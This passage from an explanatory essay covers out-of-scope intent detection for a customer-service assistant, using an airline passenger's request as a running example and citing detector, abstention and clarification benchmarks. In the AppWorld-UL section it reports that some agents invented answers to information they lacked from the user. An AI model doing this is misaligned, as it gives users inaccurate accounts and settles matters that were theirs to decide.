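*SCOPE* tests the same conflict on banking messages. Li and colleagues divided the intents in a public dataset into 38 supported and 39 unsupported ones, and had a language model paraphrase 500 messages with supported intents. With its threshold set to wrongly reject about 5% of supported messages, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 18% of the unsupported messages and all of the paraphrases. The other four detectors also rejected more paraphrases than unsupported messages. The paraphrases may share wording typical of the model that wrote them, which would make them easier to detect than the wording of real customers. Still, a detector that behaved this way at the airline would reject passengers' supported requests because of unusual wording and let most unsupported requests through.

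The same problem occurs outside customer service. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reported that out-of-scope texts are much harder to detect when they share the surface form of in-scope ones. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), seven image detectors could reject many pictures of new categories only by also rejecting many pictures whose appearance had changed but which the classifier had still labelled correctly.

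The airline can reduce the harm by setting a separate threshold for each style, using terse in-scope messages to calibrate the one for terse messages. But the system will then accept more terse out-of-scope messages as in-scope.

### Language models as detectors

A language model given a list of intents can output "none of these". *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model prompted without examples, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150. Claude detected more of the out-of-scope messages than RoBERTa (85.6% versus 58.1%) but classified fewer of the in-scope messages correctly (89.2% versus 96.0%).

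Based on the published F1 scores (85.0 for Claude and 73.0 for RoBERTa), Claude wrongly flagged about 158 of the 4,500 in-scope messages and RoBERTa about 11. Out-of-scope messages make up 18% of this test set. If they made up 5% of live traffic, as in the airline's example, about 56% of Claude's flags would be right, compared with 93% of RoBERTa's. RoBERTa could also find more out-of-scope messages if its flagging threshold were lower, so a single pair of results does not establish which is the better detector.

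The model and the prompt both affect how often a language model rejects out-of-scope input. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four models on classifying scanned documents that were all out of scope. Two models rejected 37% to 64% of them, depending on the prompt, and the others rejected 3% to 20%. The test did not measure how often the models wrongly rejected in-scope documents, so, as the paper notes, a model that rejected everything would score 100%. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that language models detected out-of-scope messages better with a shorter list of intents.

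Language models are also slower. In Rodrigues and Vas's test, Claude typically took 981 milliseconds per message and RoBERTa took 2.4. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a small classifier for most messages and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The language model receives the classifier's three most likely intents, with a description of each, and picks one or answers "out of scope".

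The language model learns to reject out-of-scope messages without seeing any in training. Each training message appears once with the classifier's top three intents and its correct label, and once with three wrong intents and the label "out of scope". The model therefore learns to reject a message when none of the options fits, which can cause errors when the wording is unfamiliar. If the classifier leaves "cancel booking" out of its top three for "cancel. 6 June", the language model will probably reject a request that the airline supports.

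Zaera and colleagues tested the method on 6,492 real messages to a deployed system with 42 intents. When the language model handled every message, fine-tuning raised its recall on out-of-scope messages from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the messages it flagged were actually in scope, much as in the airline's example.

### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain whenever it cannot reach a required accuracy. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces softmax with a function that takes the training data into account:

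pᵢ = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σⱼ (2 + q)^(d·zⱼ)

To find q, the program sorts the training examples by distance from the message and counts how many in a row, starting with the nearest, have the predicted label and were classified correctly. The value d ranges from 1 for messages very close to a training example to 0 for messages farther away than any in the calibration data.

With the passenger's logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the probability of "complaint" is 97% if q is 10 and d is 1. It falls to 39% if q is 0 and d is 0.2, and if d is 0, every label gets 33%. The same logits produce a high probability only when similar training messages support the prediction. The system then answers only if the probability and a combined measure of similarity both exceed thresholds set on calibration data.

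Schmaltz used film reviews to train two versions of a classifier that can decline to label a text. The versions were built on different language models, and the target for both was 95% accuracy on the texts they labelled. They labelled about 70% of new film reviews and met the target. On social-media posts with the same two labels, positive and negative, they labelled at most about 2% of the posts, again with at least 95% accuracy. A plain softmax threshold on one of the same language models accepted 96% of the posts, but only 78% of those were labelled correctly.

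The method is reliable on the posts mainly because it declines to answer for nearly all of them. A Bayesian alternative answered for 7% and 12% of them, with overall accuracy of 94% and 96%, though its "negative" predictions were less reliable than its "positive" ones. Abstaining this often may be right for a medical system, but at the airline it would send almost every terse passenger to staff, so the developers would still need terse training examples.

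### Responding to a flagged message

If the detector flags the message about the wheelchair, the assistant could ask an open question, such as "What would you like us to do with this?" This works best when the system has no good guess about what the user wants. But her answer may also match no label, for example "nothing, just note it."

Offering options is easier for the software because each one leads to an action it can take. A terse passenger whose request the system supports can tap "cancel my booking". None of the supported intents fits the 40 correctly flagged messages, so the list also needs "something else". Without that option, the list would push the passenger into opening a claim she did not ask for.

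Staff can handle every kind of message, but passing on all 104 flagged messages would take the most time. If the airline first offers options and passes on only the passengers who choose "something else", staff handle 40 conversations and the other 64 passengers need one extra step, assuming everyone chooses correctly. Reports of injury or mistreatment should probably go straight to a person, because a menu is a poor reply to them and a mistake could be serious. However a report is routed, the assistant should not tell the passenger it is on file until it has been stored.

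Current assistants often fail to ask when they should. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, tested agents on 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. Each task requires the agent to contact the user for at least one of three reasons:

- The instruction is ambiguous, such as "return the shirt I bought last week" when the user bought several.
- The goal is impossible, perhaps because the larger size is out of stock.
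- The user has to approve something first, such as a purchase whose price has risen.

A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts that the agent cannot find elsewhere. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, asked all the necessary questions and completed the task in 48.6% of cases. On tasks that combined several reasons, it succeeded in 35.7% of cases. Both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the model in the next test, now have successors.

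GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8% of the tasks. It completed 78.1% when its instructions included the user's answers, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. This comparison slightly overstates the gain from having the answers, because only the 41.8% figure excludes tasks in which the agent didn't ask every necessary question. Even so, most of the failures came from not getting the information rather than from being unable to use the apps.

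Some agents did not notice that anything was missing. Others noticed but invented an answer, asked a question too vague to be useful, or forgot the original instructions after receiving a reply. Some of the agents that asked the most questions had lower scores. In successful runs, 80% to 91% of the questions agents asked were ones the task required, compared with 40% to 47% in failed runs. Agents in failed runs also asked only 37% to 40% of the required questions.

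*AppWorld-UL* measures unnecessary questions but not the annoyance they cause. Its simulated user responds to them with something like "Please decide it yourself" and never abandons the conversation. To learn how real passengers react, the airline could randomly assign flagged passengers to an open question, a list of options or a member of staff, then compare how many give up and how many contact the airline again the next day. It should calculate these figures separately for terse and ordinary passengers, because if terse passengers get most of the unnecessary questions, the overall average may look acceptable even while those passengers are giving up.

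### Finding and defining the missing act

The developers can also use the flagged messages to find new labels, by converting the messages into vectors, grouping similar ones and reading a sample from each group. In the airline's example, 64 of the 104 messages belong to existing intents, so a large group may be terse cancellation requests. Those call for more training examples rather than a new label.

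Ordinary embeddings may also separate examples of a new speech act because their topics differ. Three passengers might each want a complaint put on record, one about how staff handled her wheelchair, one about a broken suitcase and one about a rude remark. Replacing the subject matter with placeholders, as Zhu and colleagues did with requests to ChatGPT, would bring out the "I'm only telling you so" that the three messages share.

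Some messages belong to no group. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which uses several language-model agents to sort texts into categories, kept CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope test messages and treated "none" as their correct category. It notes that two earlier studies removed them, which makes the task easier than sorting real rejected messages. The developers should also read some messages that the detector did not flag, since it may miss a new act that resembles a complaint.

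Examples of a rare speech act take time to collect. If a tenth of the 50 out-of-scope messages in every 1,000 are statements for the record, the airline receives five per 1,000 and the detector finds four. At that rate, the airline would need about 25,000 messages to gather 100 examples, the number of training examples CLINC150 provides for each intent.

A written definition can avoid much of this wait. A schema-guided model receives the message with a written description of each label, so developers can add a label by describing it. They can do the same in the prompt of a general language model. The airline's description might read: "The passenger wants the airline to keep an account of an event. She is not asking for compensation, an investigation or a change to a booking." The second sentence separates the new act from a complaint. "Inform", the nearest label in the ISO standard, would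 be too broad, because it also covers a passenger who gives her date of birth.

Rodrigues and Vas tested the prompted version by dividing CLINC150's intents into two sets of 75. RoBERTa, trained on one set, scored 96.8% on it and necessarily 0% on the other, because it had no output for the new labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the names of the intents in each set, scored 94.3% and 93.9%. The 93.9% may be optimistic for the airline. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so Claude may have seen it in training, and its intents are familiar requests that are easier to understand from their names than a label such as "statement for the record".

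The wording of a description can affect the result. Rodrigues and Vas point to SGD-X, a 2022 benchmark that tests how well schema-guided systems handle reworded descriptions. The rejection rates of the document models in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* also changed significantly with every change of prompt. The airline can check for this effect by writing five versions of the definition and running each on the same 200 labelled messages. If accuracy on statements for the record ranges from 60% to 90%, the result for any single version means little.

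### Adding a label without losing the old ones

If the airline uses a fine-tuned recogniser, the recogniser has to be retrained to handle the new act. Each example of the new act raises the score of the new label and lowers the scores of the others. A model retrained only on statements for the record could reach almost zero loss by giving every message that label, and would no longer recognise cancellations. The training set therefore also has to include examples of all the old acts.

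Even then, the retrained model can give the new label to messages that belong under similar, older ones. Suppose 1,000 messages include 60 complaints and five statements for the record. If the model mistakes 5% of the complaints for statements, three passengers who expected an answer will only have their complaint filed. That is a lot of harm for the sake of helping five others, and overall accuracy would barely change. The developers should run the old and new versions on the same messages and count how many answers for each old act go from right to wrong.

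Learning to reject messages can also make a system less accurate on the intents it already knew. Zaera and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered their system's in-scope accuracy on three public datasets, from 81.7% to 81.5%, from 80.6% to 74.3% and from 59.9% to 54.7%, but raised it from 76.8% to 85.6% on messages from the deployed service. They suggest that accuracy is more likely to fall where the first classifier is weak.

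Adding a new act to a language model's prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't cause this kind of forgetting. But the model can still assign messages to the new act that belong under an old one, and a longer list may make it harder to recognise when none of the acts fits, so the old acts need the same comparison here. The detector's threshold also needs to be set again, because some messages that it previously flagged correctly are now in scope.

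### What an assistant without a label list still needs

Some developers would skip this and let a general assistant respond to whatever the passenger says. This is reasonable, because a good language model can probably recognize that she wants a record made but no claim filed, even if nobody has defined that speech act. Requiring the model to choose a label first could lose important details, such as her wish that the airline not contact the staff involved.

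Even an assistant that understands her needs somewhere to record her account. If its only functions are cancel, rebook and refund, it can sympathise but not do what she asks. The airline has to decide whether to build a function that stores statements, who may read them, how long to keep them and whether she gets a reference number. It also has to decide which actions the assistant may take on an implied request and which need a clear yes. *AppWorld-UL* shows that an agent that settles such questions for itself may invent answers.

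The airline also needs labels to measure how often its assistant fails. The assistant may reply to every passenger without a list of speech acts, but the airline cannot calculate the assistant's success rate on statements for the record until someone defines what counts as such a statement and marks each one in the transcripts.
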